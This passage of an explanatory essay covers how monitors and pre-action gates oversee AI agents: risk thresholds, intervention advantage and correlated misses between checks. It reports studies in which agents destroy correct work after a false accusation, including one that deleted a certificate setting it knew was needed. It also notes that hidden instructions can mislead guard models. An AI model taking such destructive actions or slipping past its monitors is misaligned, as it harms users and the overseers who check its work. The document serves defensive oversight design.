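The false positive rate may be the easiest of these to improve. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary coding actions, but it missed 17 percent of overeager ones. A guard with those rates would lower the cost of checking refunds in advance to about $168, less than the cost of the morning review.

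The shop can estimate *p* by having staff examine a random sample of past refunds, including those that no check flagged. A sample of 500 would contain about 10 overpayments, which would put *p* between roughly 1 and 4 percent. Even the top of that range is well below the 8 percent at which the decision changes. Staff would also find some of the errors that the existing checks miss.

Expected cost is an average, so it can be low even when a rare error would be disastrous. If one bad refund in a thousand could bankrupt the shop, the shop should cap the size of refunds whatever the expected cost. The model also leaves out the benefit of finding the cause of an error in a late review and preventing the next one, so it understates the value of reviewing at least some actions afterwards.

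### Intervention advantage

The model above chooses a timing for a whole class of actions. During a run, the harness has to decide whether to stop one particular action. Many monitors estimate the risk that the run will fail and intervene when the estimate crosses a threshold. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey, argue that this risk alone can't settle the decision. They recommend estimating the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue:

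*A* = E[*U* | intervene, history] − E[*U* | continue, history]

Here *U* is the value of the outcome, and the history is everything that has happened in the run so far. Two runs can have the same risk but very different advantages. In the survey's example, one agent opens the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and another emails the wrong person, which may not be.

The shop's numbers show how far apart the thresholds can be. Let *q* be the probability that this particular action is harmful, given what the check knows, and *v* the share of the harm that stopping now would prevent. Ignoring the small cost of handling a correct alarm, the advantage of stopping is *q* × *v* × *H* − (1 − *q*) × *F*, which is positive when

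*q* > *F* / (*F* + *v* × *H*)

Before an email goes out, *v* is 1, and the shop should stop it if the chance of harm is above 0.3 percent. For a refund with no later review, the threshold is 7 percent. Once the email has been sent, *v* is 0, and stopping the agent gains nothing even if the check puts the chance of harm at 100 percent.

According to Lin and colleagues, a simple risk threshold is enough when the only alternative to acting is to abstain at a fixed penalty, because the benefit of abstaining then always rises with the risk. In an agent's run, however, the drawbacks and benefits of stepping in change as the task proceeds. The survey notes that handing over to somebody else is most valuable before an irreversible step, so a useful warning has to be early as well as accurate.

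Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) proposed this idea in *Calibration Is Not Control* and tested it on ALFWorld, the simulated household chores. To see what each choice would have achieved from the same position, they replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried letting the agent carry on, handing the task to an expert, and quitting.

When a monitor put the risk of failure above 70 percent, handing the task to an expert was the best choice in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent. The risk score didn't show which tasks an expert could still complete and which were beyond recovery. A standard correction to the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but it didn't improve decisions based on the score because it left the cases ranked in the same order.

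Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, led to better decisions. The average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, with the same inputs, model type and decision rule.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, took over whenever the monitor decided to hand over.

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
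|---|---|---|
| When the risk of failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| When the predicted value of handing over is high enough | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Both monitors could also give up on a task, so part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to do so. The gains were much smaller on simulated science tasks and maths problems, and indistinguishable from zero on HotpotQA. On the maths problems and HotpotQA, the only help available was the same model checking its own answer, so a better monitor could add little. The tests measured completed tasks and their cost, not harm to outsiders.

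These results help explain why tuning a risk threshold often fails. The threshold changes how often the harness interrupts the agent, but not whether the agent benefits from being interrupted. When Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 on one agent, it completed 43 to 54 percent of its HotpotQA tasks, compared with 57 percent without interruptions. A critic more than 20 times larger predicted failure no better.

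A shop could collect this kind of training data in a simulated store, where it can replay a run and try several endings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, running both the continuation and the handover took about twice the resources of running the continuation alone. In a separate test, they kept 92 percent of the gain with a quarter of the extra runs.

### Holding only irreversible calls

An operator may want to hold only the calls that are hard to undo, such as those in the top reversibility classes. An experiment with falsely accused agents shows how much holding such calls can prevent.

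Suppose the shop's agent refunds the right customer, but a manager then writes that the refund went to the wrong person. The payment company has the records that would prove the manager mistaken. If the agent accepts the blame and takes the money back, it reverses a correct refund.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 365 tasks of this kind in areas such as coding, banking and file management. In each, the work was correct before the accusation arrived. The agent had some evidence that the work was correct but could not get the facts that would settle the matter, and the accusation didn't say what to change. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of later events on the work as the agent left it.

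Agents can damage correct work even after recognising the evidence that supports it. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the setting would take secure connections offline, but deleted it anyway. In more than half of the runs where Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work, it had first cited evidence supporting that work. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

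The researchers then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different harnesses.

- The evidence rule is an instruction to the agent. It must present new evidence that can be checked in its workspace before it deletes, rolls back or reverses verified work. The harness doesn't enforce the rule.
- The irreversible-action gate is a pre-action check in the harness. It holds the same kinds of call until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.
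- The live-signal gate adds a monitor that follows the run. The gate holds a destructive call only if the recent record suggests that the agent has wrongly accepted blame or ignored evidence.

| Remedy | Runs that damaged correct work | Range across the eight combinations | Runs that accepted at least part of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 30.0–49.9% | 39.4% |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 5.1–31.7% | 17.3% |
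| Irreversible-action gate | 11.9% | 5.1–16.7% | 23.1% |
| Live-signal gate | 10.8% | 6.8–23.4% | 18.5% |

The plain gate, which holds only irreversible calls, cut the damage by about 72 percent on average, compared with 69 percent for the evidence rule and 74 percent for the live-signal gate. The live-signal gate worked best in three of the eight combinations of model and harness, the plain gate in three, and the evidence rule in two. The plain gate had the best worst case, at 16.7 percent. The evidence rule did very well with MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 Sol still damaged correct work in 31.7 percent of its Codex runs under that rule.

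The gate reduced damage more than it reduced false confessions. An agent can still wrongly apologise for a refund, but that is much easier to correct than wrongly taking the money back.

The experiment doesn't measure the harm the gates can do, because every accusation in it was false. A gate that blocked every destructive call would have scored perfectly. In a real shop, some complaints are justified, and a gate that delays the agent's correction leaves the customer with the original mistake for longer. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations to the tasks, which would make it possible to measure the false positive rate.

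The result also affects the cost of late review. The $1 assumed for a false alarm the next morning covers a staff member taking a quick look. If an agent instead responds to the false alarm by trying to fix the supposed error, it can destroy correct work. Repairs that would be hard to undo therefore need their own check beforehand.

### Combining checks

In the refund example, the shop can combine a pre-action check with the morning review. Replacing the review with the check saves money only if the average overpayment is above $172. Adding the check to the review saves money once the average is above about $44, because the two together let much less harm through than either does alone. At the assumed average of $40, the review alone is still slightly cheaper, at $222 compared with $235 for both.

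A later review can also justify a less strict earlier check. The morning review would recover 76 percent of the average overpayment (0.95 × 0.80), so stopping a $40 overpayment in advance saves only $9.60. The threshold for blocking a refund then rises from 7 to about 24 percent. The threshold for blocking the email doesn't rise comparably, because a later review can do so little about it.

The $44 figure assumes that the two checks fail independently. Only then do their miss rates multiply, so that two checks that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions together miss 1 percent. If they tend to miss the same actions, the combined rate is higher. Lin and colleagues use the standard formula for two linked yes-or-no outcomes to describe successive steps of an agent's run. Applied to two checks, it becomes

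probability that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and, for two checks with equal miss rates, 1 if they always miss the same actions.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Misses were correlated in Anthropic's test with planted commands. The paid testers refused about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through.

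Two guard models are likely to share mistakes if they come from the same developer or read the same misleading text. Running the second one later doesn't guarantee independence. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitors accepted a false premise they had read in a model's reasoning. Giving the second check different evidence helps more. For example, a guard model could read the conversation with the customer, while a fixed rule compares the refund with the price in the order record. The rule would still catch a refund above that price even if instructions hidden in the customer's message misled the guard.

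For refunds, the shop can tolerate some overlap in what the two checks miss. In the worst case, the guard has also missed every overpayment that the morning review misses. Adding the guard then saves money starting at about $52 instead of $44.

Extra checks also add false alarms. If either of two checks can block an action and each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless actions, together they block nearly 10 percent of harmless actions when their errors are independent. Blocking only the actions that both checks flag reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through, as in auto mode's two stages.

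The live-signal gate can limit that disruption. When a monitor running in parallel flags something suspicious, it can make the harness hold the next call that would be hard to undo, rather than stop the agent right away. In the shop, after an alarm about a mismatched lookup, the harness would hold the refund and the email until somebody had checked the order number.
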